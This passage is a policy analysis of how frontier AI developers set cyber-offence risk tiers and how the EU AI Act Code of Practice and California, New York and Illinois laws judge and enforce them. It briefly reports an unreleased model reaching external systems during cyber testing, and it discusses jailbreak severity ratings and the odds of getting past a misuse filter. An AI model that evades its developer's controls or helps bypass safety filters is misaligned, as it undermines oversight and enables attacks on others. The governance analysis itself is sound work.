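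The model was available again by 4 July. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic published more detail on how it sorts cyber-related prompts into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

A scale based on capability should put two models with similar abilities in the same tier. Mythos Preview went to a few selected organisations and Fable 5 to the public, so the difference in access had to come from the safeguards. The US government's objection also concerned those safeguards, so an official who knew only the capability tier would not have known what was in dispute.

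OpenAI's decision is easier to connect to a published scale. Its models had improved rapidly at capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI warned at the time that coming models might reach the High level of its Preparedness Framework. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reached that level.

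In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. The results were preliminary and came from internal tests, according to *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026). OpenAI's practice has been to treat a threshold as crossed when it cannot rule that out, but it did not claim to have shown that Astra could do everything in the Critical definition.

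The first restrictions applied to OpenAI's own research. A week later, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. It had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework. The immediate reason was that an unreleased model had reached external systems during cyber testing, so Astra's rating does not fully explain these steps, but they are consistent with the rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development.

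OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name. Under its own rule, it must have judged that the safeguards left an acceptable level of risk.

OpenAI announced Astra's rating on the Preparedness scale, while its summary for the AI Office uses Tiers 1 to 3. Tiers 2 and 3 seem to correspond to High and Critical. If they do, OpenAI's cautious reading would put Astra in Tier 3, the highest tier. OpenAI could argue that failing to rule out a tier is different from reaching it. But if it treats the tier as reached, as it has done before, it needs a Tier 4 to satisfy Measure 4.1, and the May framework doesn't contain one.

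### The same capability in four frameworks

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how several firms map the ways different attackers might use a model to cause harm. This helps explain why the companies' tiers often use the same factors, namely the attacker's skill, the novelty of the attack, the strength of the target and the amount of human help. But the companies combine these factors differently. The table applies the public wording of four frameworks to four hypothetical models, each before any safeguards are applied.

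| What the model can do | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs known attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended companies, but finds no new flaws | Tier 2 | Depends on the expected harm | Above Medium; High if the attacks are highly disruptive | Below the threshold |
| Helps someone with undergraduate knowledge of hacking to find new, valuable flaws and automate attacks on them | Tier 2 | Probably at the critical level | Probably High | At the threshold |
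| Helps a state's best hackers devise new ways into hardened networks, but is little use to anyone else | No clear tier | Depends on the expected harm | Critical | Probably below the threshold |
| Finds new flaws in many hardened critical systems and writes working exploits without human help | Tier 3 | At the critical level | Critical | At the threshold |

The four frameworks agree closely on the last model, which any sensible scale should rate as dangerous. They roughly agree on the second, which is close to Amazon's definition. The first and third would cause real disputes.

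The first model can do a great deal of damage, because many victims run software with flaws that are already public. It meets OpenAI's Tier 2, for which automating whole operations is enough. It doesn't meet Amazon's public threshold for a critical capability, which requires new vulnerabilities, even though a criminal group could use it to attack thousands of companies that are slow to install updates. Microsoft's scale has a gap between Medium, which stops at help with planning, and High, which requires highly disruptive or destructive attacks, so an evaluator would have to decide where a steady stream of ordinary break-ins belongs.

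The third model, a powerful assistant for a large intelligence agency, raises the opposite problem. Microsoft's top tier includes it, because that tier explicitly covers expert attackers with ample resources. Amazon defines its threshold by a moderately skilled attacker, who would gain little from it. The model falls between OpenAI's Tier 2, which concerns uplift to small organisations, and Tier 3, which concerns models that carry out the work themselves. Yet the Code's definition of cyber offence covers such a model if it significantly raises the damage that attackers could do, so a signatory whose tiers are based only on less skilled attackers has covered half of the definition.

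Whether a tier joins capabilities with "and" or "or" can matter as much as the choice of attacker. Amazon requires a model to help with both discovering vulnerabilities and automating their exploitation. Microsoft gives finding new exploit chains or developing complex malware as examples of what can make an attack highly disruptive. A model that was strong at exploitation but weak at discovery could therefore reach High under Microsoft's wording and stay below Amazon's threshold. Epoch AI read the evidence as showing that Mythos had made a clear advance in exploitation and a less clear one in discovery. Mythos might well pass both thresholds, because an unclear improvement in discovery doesn't mean that a model is bad at it.

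The companies also use different baselines to assess their models. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Amazon compares its model with public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Microsoft also includes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in its baseline.

If someone released a free model nearly as good at hacking as the best commercial ones, Google would still place its own model at the same level, although it could consider the free model when deciding whether to accept the risk. Microsoft's rating of its own model could fall, because that model would add less to what attackers already have. Amazon's evaluators would have to decide whether the free model is an "existing tool". A fall in one company's cyber ratings could therefore reflect better safeguards, a weaker model, or only the arrival of a dangerous competitor.

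OpenAI has solved this problem for biological and chemical weapons. It judges whether a model helps beginners make them by comparing the model with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's cyber tiers have no such date. Adding one would keep a model's rating from falling merely because attackers had gained another way to do the same damage.

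## Justifying a release to the AI Office, and how the Office can object

The AI Office does not approve models before launch. Each signatory applies its own cyber tiers, decides under Measure 4.2 of the Code whether to release the model, and then justifies that decision in a Model Report.

### The release decision

Samwald and colleagues allow a signatory to develop a model, put it on the market or use it only if the signatory has found the systemic risks acceptable. A company therefore can't keep running an unacceptably risky model for its own engineers, even if no customer has access.

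If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory has to act before it proceeds. It has to withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw or recall it if it is already on the market, "as necessary". It also has to add safeguards and then repeat the whole assessment, starting with identifying risks, because a safeguard can create new ones. For example, a programme that gives vetted security firms fuller access also gives criminals a reason to steal those firms' accounts.

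In the earlier example, a model solved 30 of 100 expert hacking tasks, two more than the signatory's rule allowed. Suppose the signatory now reserves exploit-writing for vetted firms and filters everyone else's requests. Its second assessment has to cover both the filtered public version and the version for vetted firms.

### What goes into the Model Report

Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to give its reasons for proceeding:

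- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used;
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how it made the decision, and whether outside evaluators or others, such as governments, influenced it.

Under Measure 7.3, the signatory reports its risk estimates and all relevant test results, and explains how it ran and scored the tests. It compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model at its full ability, and describes the limitations of each safeguard. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples may let an official tell whether a model failed a hacking task for lack of skill or because the test software crashed.

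Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update the report if one of the conditions it listed under Measure 7.2 comes true and materially undermines the justification. If a company writes a condition as vague as "if circumstances change significantly", it is hard for anyone to show that the condition has been met.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full version up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim report containing the justification without delay. Officials may therefore see the complete evidence only after customers have the model. They see the tiers sooner, in the signatory's Framework, but a first Framework may reach them only about a week before launch.

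The signatory may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. This exception could matter for cyber offence because governments may want to keep details of unpatched vulnerabilities secret.

### An adequate and an inadequate justification

The table shows two ways to justify the release in the example. The loss figures come from the earlier hospital scenario, in which the model without safeguards added EUR 250 million a year to ransomware losses.

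| Element | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The model is in Tier 2 | 30 of 100 tasks solved; 95% interval from 22% to 40% |
| Safety margin | A conservative margin | 12 percentage points, based on the previous model's gains after release; with this margin, Tier 3 remains possible |
| Safeguards | Strong filters prevent misuse | Outside testers obtained no working exploit from the public version in 300 attempts |
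| Remaining risk | Low | EUR 50 million to EUR 100 million a year in added losses, with reasons for accepting them |
| When the justification fails | If circumstances change significantly | Someone publishes a reliable way past the filter; new tools raise the score by more than 12 points; someone steals a vetted firm's account |

The adequate version lets an official check how the safeguards lead to the remaining risk. When none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). A criminal can try more than once. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

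1 − 0.99^k.

If the company closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker has about an 18% chance of success, and the added loss is about EUR 45 million. An attacker who opens more accounts and makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance, which raises the loss to almost EUR 100 million. The company therefore can't claim near-perfect protection on the basis of no successes in 300 attempts.

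The official could still object that the attempts aren't independent, because once one person finds a way past the filter, others can copy it. The official could also disagree that EUR 100 million a year is acceptable. With the inadequate version, neither discussion could begin until the company supplied the missing figures and reasons.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office usually starts with a technical compliance dialogue with the company. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

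The AI Office can then demand information. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing a particular method, so that they can supply both on request. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation.

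If the documents don't show whether the company has complied, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the board of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets it do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how far this access can go. The European Commission can ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and any level of access that the company's own employees have. It can make the company turn off logging so the company can't watch the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

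The AI Office's power to test models itself is probably the most useful one in a dispute about cyber tiers, because the Office could run a shared set of hacking tests on models without their filters instead of relying on companies to report their scores.

The Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict access to a model or take it off the market. Before it imposes a fine, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures first, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement of the Act.

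A company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. The signatory in the example might commit to treating any model that solves 30% of the tasks as Tier 3. That one company would then have a fixed numerical threshold, and the Commission could reopen the case if the company broke its commitment.

### Arguing that a tier is too lax

An official who thinks a tier is too lax must tie the objection to a legal duty. The Code requires "appropriate" tiers, and its glossary defines the word as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Suppose a signatory's own scenarios show that a model solving 35% of the tasks would let a small gang break into hundreds of companies. It would then be hard to call a rule suitable if it allows general release with ordinary safeguards for models solving up to 50%.

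The Framework as a whole must be state of the art, which gives the AI Office a standard that goes beyond "best practice". The glossary's definition of best practice depends on what developers accept, so if every developer set lax tiers, they could all be following best practice. Officials can look for the state of the art in published research as well as in rival companies' Frameworks.

Recital (i) of the Code calls for purposive interpretation, which means reading each provision in light of its aim, here the assessment and mitigation of systemic risk. This counts against a top risk tier that no model could reach, even if it meets the literal wording of Measure 4.1. Recital (g) applies the precautionary principle to risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, so a developer can't treat a lack of data on AI-assisted attacks as evidence that the risk is small.

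### The developer's reply

The developer's best argument is that it exceeded no numerical limit, because neither the Code nor the Act sets one for cyber offence. Under general principles of EU law, the Commission must prove an infringement before it can fine a company, and the company must have been able to foresee what the law required.

The developer can also cite recitals (c) and (f) of the Code. Recital (c) makes the required degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk. Recital (f) accepts that finding the best safety methods "remains an evolving challenge" and favours alternatives that are more efficient and at least as safe. The developer could therefore argue that it had chosen a reasonable method in a young field, and that the AI Office merely preferred a different one.

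These arguments should be persuasive if the company gave careful reasons for a 50% boundary and the AI Office would have chosen 30%, but they are much weaker if the company gave no real reasons. EU courts have accepted broad wording in rules that carry penalties, especially for businesses that can take legal advice, and a signatory has specifically committed to justifying its tiers. Recital (f) also applies only if the company can show that its alternative is as safe. The AI Office will therefore probably find it easier to win a case about a missing safety margin or an unexplained change to a tier than one about the boundary itself.

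The lack of a numerical threshold is also a weaker defence against an order to reduce a risk than against a fine for past conduct. The Act (European Union, 2024) provides for mitigation measures where there are "identified systemic risks", and the Commission could use its own tests to show such a risk. If the company then refused an order to restrict exploit-writing, it could be fined for the refusal without anyone having to decide whether 50% had been an appropriate boundary. The company could still challenge the order in court.

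### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Many of the questions concerned copyright, and a smaller group of companies received questions about safety and security.

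Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, outlined the Commission's safety questions for AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Some developers received no request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

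No question in this outline was about where companies set their cyber tiers, although the full questionnaires may have covered this. Most were about practices that a company can describe and an official can check. They are still relevant to cyber offence, because a stolen model has no filters and monitoring may reveal misuse that the tests missed.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, saw the requests as the end of a very cooperative period. He wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv, a company that doesn't answer gets a second request and can be fined if it ignores that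 too. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported Virkkunen's figures of more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The Commission then announced 38 more staff, but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a *New York Times* report from late September that still put the safety unit at about 40.

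Forty people would be roughly three to eight for each of the 5 to 15 companies that the Code's drafters had in mind, and they would have to cover all four specified risks and every new model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the policy organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An open letter that Pour Demain helped write argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them, according to the summary in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

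### How the Commission is interpreting vague terms

The Commission appears to have published no guidance on risk tiers or cyber offence. Such guidance would matter a great deal because recital (i) requires signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act.

The Commission has begun to clarify other parts of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) deals with Commitment 8, under which a signatory decides who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It interprets the commitment first by the ordinary meaning of the text, then by the surrounding provisions and related law, and finally by the purpose of the rule. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a reading should give a rule practical effect. It then gives a list of priorities and a detailed checklist, informed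 by practice in other safety-critical industries.

The same method would make the meaning of "appropriate" tiers more specific. The surrounding provisions include the duty to show that the tiers keep risk acceptable, and *effet utile* would count against a tier with no consequences. Proportionality would help a developer that objected to expensive tests for a weak model. But Commitment 8 was easier to start with, because the Code already lists four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. The Code has no model set of cyber tiers, and the comparison with other industries would lead to the numerical limits that nuclear and aviation regulators use.

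Without common guidance, companies' reports are hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October by GovAI, which researches AI governance, found this problem in reporting on biological risk. Developers have considerable discretion and differ in their methods, reporting formats and the baselines against which they measure a model's effect. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting uplift and a named response for each capability threshold.

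The finding about baselines applies well to cyber offence, because the same provisions of the Code give developers discretion, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft already use different baselines in their public cyber frameworks. Differences in test methods should be easier to fix for cyber, because officials can give several models the same vulnerable program and check automatically whether each exploit works. Measuring how much a model helps someone with laboratory work is slower and may require human volunteers. But a shared test wouldn't determine how much harm the AI Office should accept.

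*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) proposes a public list of the choices behind each safety claim, which could help with the parts that a shared test can't cover. Companies would disclose decisions such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but could still make them as they liked. Signatories must explain their release decision in the Model Report and supply other key decisions on request, so Martino Lena's claim that nobody compels developers to disclose these as decisions is too strong for them. However, the public sees little of what signatories disclose.

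GovAI also found that evaluations cover ordinary public release more consistently than trusted-access programmes, which give selected users a less restricted model. This gap may be even more serious for cyber offence, because developers have relied on such programmes for their strongest hacking models. Two companies could both report that only vetted defenders can obtain exploits, even if one checks a passport and the other requires years of documented security work.

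## What the figures in California, New York and Illinois settle

California, New York and Illinois use the same numerical thresholds for how bad an outcome must be before a developer has to plan for it, which the EU defined only in words. The thresholds cover several kinds of catastrophe, including cyber-attacks. They measure harm to people and property, so a developer still has to decide how good at hacking a model may become, much as a signatory of the Code does.

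### One definition in three laws

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), or SB 53 for short, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or there is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

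- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyber-attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under SB 53, deaths and serious injuries count together, so two deaths and 49 serious injuries are enough. Property includes intangible property, which probably covers data and money in bank accounts, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count. The victims don't have to live in California or the United States. The law doesn't define "cyberattack", "serious injury" or "incident".

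The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat this definition almost word for word. The laws differ mainly in their dates, penalties and outside checks.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
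| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

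In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard because developers of the most advanced models will operate in these states as well as the rest of the country.

Earlier bills in California and New York used other figures. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of the present law. For cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure, SB 1047 set the threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It counted a series of attacks together and covered models that only gave precise instructions for an attack.

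In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, S. 6953-B, which covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that used much of the Californian text. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

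The compromise widened the definition by roughly halving the number of casualties needed to meet it. But it dropped a rule that forbade developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 had contained a similar prohibition.

### The conditions on cyber-attacks

Three conditions narrow the definition further for cyber-attacks. The model must act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, which excludes an attack that a criminal directs step by step. The model must also contribute materially to the harm, which excludes an attack where a gang used it only to proofread the ransom note. Financial harm counts only as damage to or loss of property, so the income a hospital loses from cancelled operations may not qualify.

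The oversight condition excludes more than any other. Much of the danger from a model that is good at hacking comes from the help it gives human attackers, and the Code's definition expressly includes lowering barriers to entry. Under the state laws, a model that turns a beginner into a competent attacker poses a catastrophic cyber risk only if the model then carries out the attack largely by itself.

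It is unclear how much a human has to do before oversight becomes "meaningful". Suppose a criminal gives the model a list of targets in the evening and returns in the morning to collect the ransoms. The criminal chose the victims but supervised none of the break-ins, so a court could reasonably find that the model acted without meaningful oversight. The case is harder if the criminal approves each ransom demand.

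A prosecutor could argue that a criminal's supervision should never count, because human oversight is supposed to prevent harm. SB 53 requires courts to construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives this argument some support. But the definition does not distinguish between responsible and criminal supervisors, so the argument stretches its ordinary meaning considerably.

All three laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). This exclusion covers explanations of well-known attack methods, but it wouldn't cover a newly discovered flaw that no one has published.

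### The four test cases under the figures

| Test case | Does the harm exceed 50 people or $1 billion? | Position under the state definition |
|---|---|---|
| Crude phishing sent to fifty million people | Possibly, in money | Outside, because humans run the fraud and the text is easy to find elsewhere |
| Phishing in which the model writes to each victim and handles the replies | Possibly, in money | Inside if losses can exceed $1 billion and the campaign is one incident |
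| A year of undetected spying in one ministry | Almost certainly not | Outside |
| Ransomware in hospitals, with two deaths and EUR 300 million in losses | No | This attack is below both figures |
| Working exploits for common software, never used | No harm yet | Inside if the model could foreseeably carry out a large enough attack by itself |

The phishing campaign could easily exceed the $1 billion figure. It would do so if 1% of the fifty million recipients lost a little over $2,000 each. The crude version still falls outside the definition, because the model only wrote a short notice about a missed parcel, which people then sent. In the personalised version, the model deceives the victims itself, which would be theft by false pretence if a human did it. The dispute would then be about whether fifty million separate conversations are a "single incident". Nobody would have to decide whether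 the campaign is "sophisticated", the word that causes most of the difficulty under the Code.

Espionage fits the state definition badly. The spies copied documents without removing the originals, and these laws put no dollar value on national security. The cost of rebuilding the ministry's network might count as property damage, but it would hardly reach $1 billion. The Code's definition covers a model that could enter fifty ministries, but such a model would fit the state definition little better unless the spies could also use their access to destroy something.

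To reach the figures in California, New York and Illinois, the hospital attack would have to cause at least 49 serious injuries in addition to the two deaths, or nearly three times the financial loss at recent exchange rates. Some of the EUR 300 million may not count as property loss. On the best reading of the Code, the attack falls within the definition of cyber offence without this additional harm.

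However, the state laws define a risk, so a developer can't dismiss a model just because one attack stayed below the figures. If the model broke into the hospitals without supervision, and only luck or a quick response kept the damage to EUR 300 million, a larger attack may be foreseeable, and the developer would have to consider how much damage it could do. If a gang directed the break-ins, the oversight condition would exclude the attack even if it had cost EUR 3 billion.

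That condition also decides the case of the unused exploits. If ten thousand organisations each lost a little over $100,000, the total would exceed $1 billion, and a flaw in widely used software could expose far more organisations than that. But if the model only writes the exploit and a person launches it, the person carries out the cyber-attack. So although this is the clearest of the four cases under the Code, it is uncertain under the state laws, which have exact figures.

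### What the figures leave to the developer

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, including mitigation, outside assessment, protection against theft and risks from its internal use of models. Another subject is the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The company chooses these thresholds, since the law refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". They "may include" several tiers, but a single threshold is enough.

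New York and Illinois use the same wording for thresholds. New York also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which could help a regulator who objects to a vague framework. None of the laws specifies what score on a hacking test is too high or requires developers to use a particular test.

The signatory in the earlier example restricts a model once it can solve 50% of a set of expert hacking tasks. The figures in the state laws don't determine whether that limit should be 50% or 30%. To choose, the company would have to estimate what a model with each score could do and how likely this was to lead to a disaster above one of those figures. Under the Code, it has to make the same kind of estimates and also decide what size of harm to worry about.

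The figures do make one calculation easier to standardise. Murray and colleagues suggested reporting the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, and a limit of $1 billion supplies the amount. Suppose a company expects its model to carry out 100 successful attacks a year without supervision, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing more than $1 billion in damage. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year is

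1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100 ≈ 1%.

If each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance instead, the annual probability is about 9.5%. A company with little experience of billion-dollar attacks would struggle to tell which estimate is closer. The laws specify how severe the harm must be, but they describe the required probability only as "material" and don't state whether 1% or 9.5% qualifies.

Under the Code, tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The signatory must also justify the tiers and leave a safety margin. SB 53 contains none of these requirements, so a developer could satisfy its wording on thresholds with something like "the model substantially increases the risk of a catastrophic cyber-attack". That would be hard to defend under Measure 4.1 of the Code.

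### Whether a developer has to stop

None of the three laws forbids a developer from releasing a model because its risk is too high. The developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the framework allows it, the developer can find a serious risk, describe it accurately and still release the model.

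New York and Illinois each ban large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and doesn't have to show that the model is safe.

All three laws require a developer to comply with its own framework, so any firm limit it writes there is binding, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks it. If a developer writes that it will never release a model that solves at least half of its hacking tasks, and then releases one that solves 60%, it has broken the law. It would not have broken the law if it had written only that it "may consider" delaying such a model.

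Vague promises are therefore safer for the company than exact ones. Stelling and colleagues had already found vague wording in frameworks that companies wrote before any of these laws existed. The Code gives companies less reason to be vague, because the AI Office can object to the tiers themselves as well as to a failure to follow them.

A developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under SB 53, a company whose new model exceeded its old limit could apparently raise the limit, launch the model, and publish the explanation weeks later. An attorney general might argue that the company had made misleading statements about its framework in the meantime. All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

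The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum is 3% of revenue. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might worry a company more than the fine.

### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

The federal government had not displaced any of the three laws by the end of November 2026, though Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes its attempts. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation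 would override some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. No court had yet ruled on that argument in a case about the frontier laws.

Congress has that power, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, under which more protective state laws would remain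 in force. The bill has not passed.

Its text is still a useful comparison, because Obernolte and Trahan kept the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but changed the conditions around them. They added "cyber" to the list of weapons. A model could then pose a catastrophic risk by helping a person with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, even if the model didn't act alone. This would cover a model that finds a zero-day in common software and writes the exploit for someone else to launch, if the attack could do enough damage.

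The bill also defines an acceptable level of mitigation, which the state laws don't. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers against this test.

The test could be very permissive. If a model brings $5 billion in benefits a year and has a 10% annual chance of causing a $20 billion attack, the expected loss is $2 billion a year. On a simple calculation the benefits exceed the loss, though the victims of the attack may not be the people who benefited. An assessor could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but the definition doesn't require it.

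The bill goes further than the state laws in emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer challenged it, and each violation could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

### Comparing the obligations question by question

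| Question | State laws | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Models above 10^26 operations; framework duties above $500 million in revenue | Models presumed to have high-impact capabilities above 10^25 operations, plus others the Commission designates |
| What must the developer assess? | The risk of a single incident above the figures, through listed conduct | Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, with no figures, and other systemic risks the signatory identifies |
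| When must it stop? | When its own framework requires it | When the risk is unacceptable under its own criteria, or the Commission orders it |
| What could a court verify afterwards? | Deaths, property losses, publication, false statements and compliance with the framework | The same kind of record-keeping facts, plus whether the tiers and margins were appropriate |

The state laws are clearer about who is covered. A company can calculate its training compute and revenue in advance, and no body in the three states can bring in a model from below the threshold, as the Commission can in the EU. The EU's compute threshold is just as exact, but it creates only a presumption. A company with a model at 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to be covered in the EU but is outside all three state laws.

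California's legislators instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of covered models and developers every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check. It doesn't have to review the casualty and damage figures, so inflation will gradually make the $1 billion threshold easier to reach unless legislators change it.

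The figures set a definite threshold for the size of the harm to assess, but the other criteria are less definite. An engineer can exclude a scenario whose worst plausible outcome is $100 million. If a scenario might cost anywhere from $300 million to $3 billion, the threshold falls within that range, and the engineer also has to predict how closely the attackers would supervise the model. The Code leaves the size of the harm open to argument, but it always requires cyber offence to be assessed, even when a human attacker is involved.

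Neither system sets a number at which a developer must stop. The EU's system is still stronger, because a signatory may go ahead only if it has judged the risk acceptable, and the Commission can restrict a model even if the signatory's own tiers allow it. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have connected the two systems by treating certain developers as complying with a state duty if they agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act. SB 315 as enacted accepts equivalent federal rules as a substitute but doesn't mention European ones.

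After a disaster, a court could count the dead, but experts would still disagree about how much property the victims lost and how much the model contributed. To find out whether a human supervised the attack, the court might need records that only the attackers or the developer had. Most violations do not require a disaster, since a developer breaks these laws by failing to publish a document, making a false statement or ignoring its own framework. In those cases the court would probably focus on the company's own wording.

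Illinois will make this wording easier to check from 2028. Every year, an independent auditor will examine unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions. The auditor can find that a developer applied its limit of 50% on a hacking test, but the law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether that limit was too high.

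### Rules and standards

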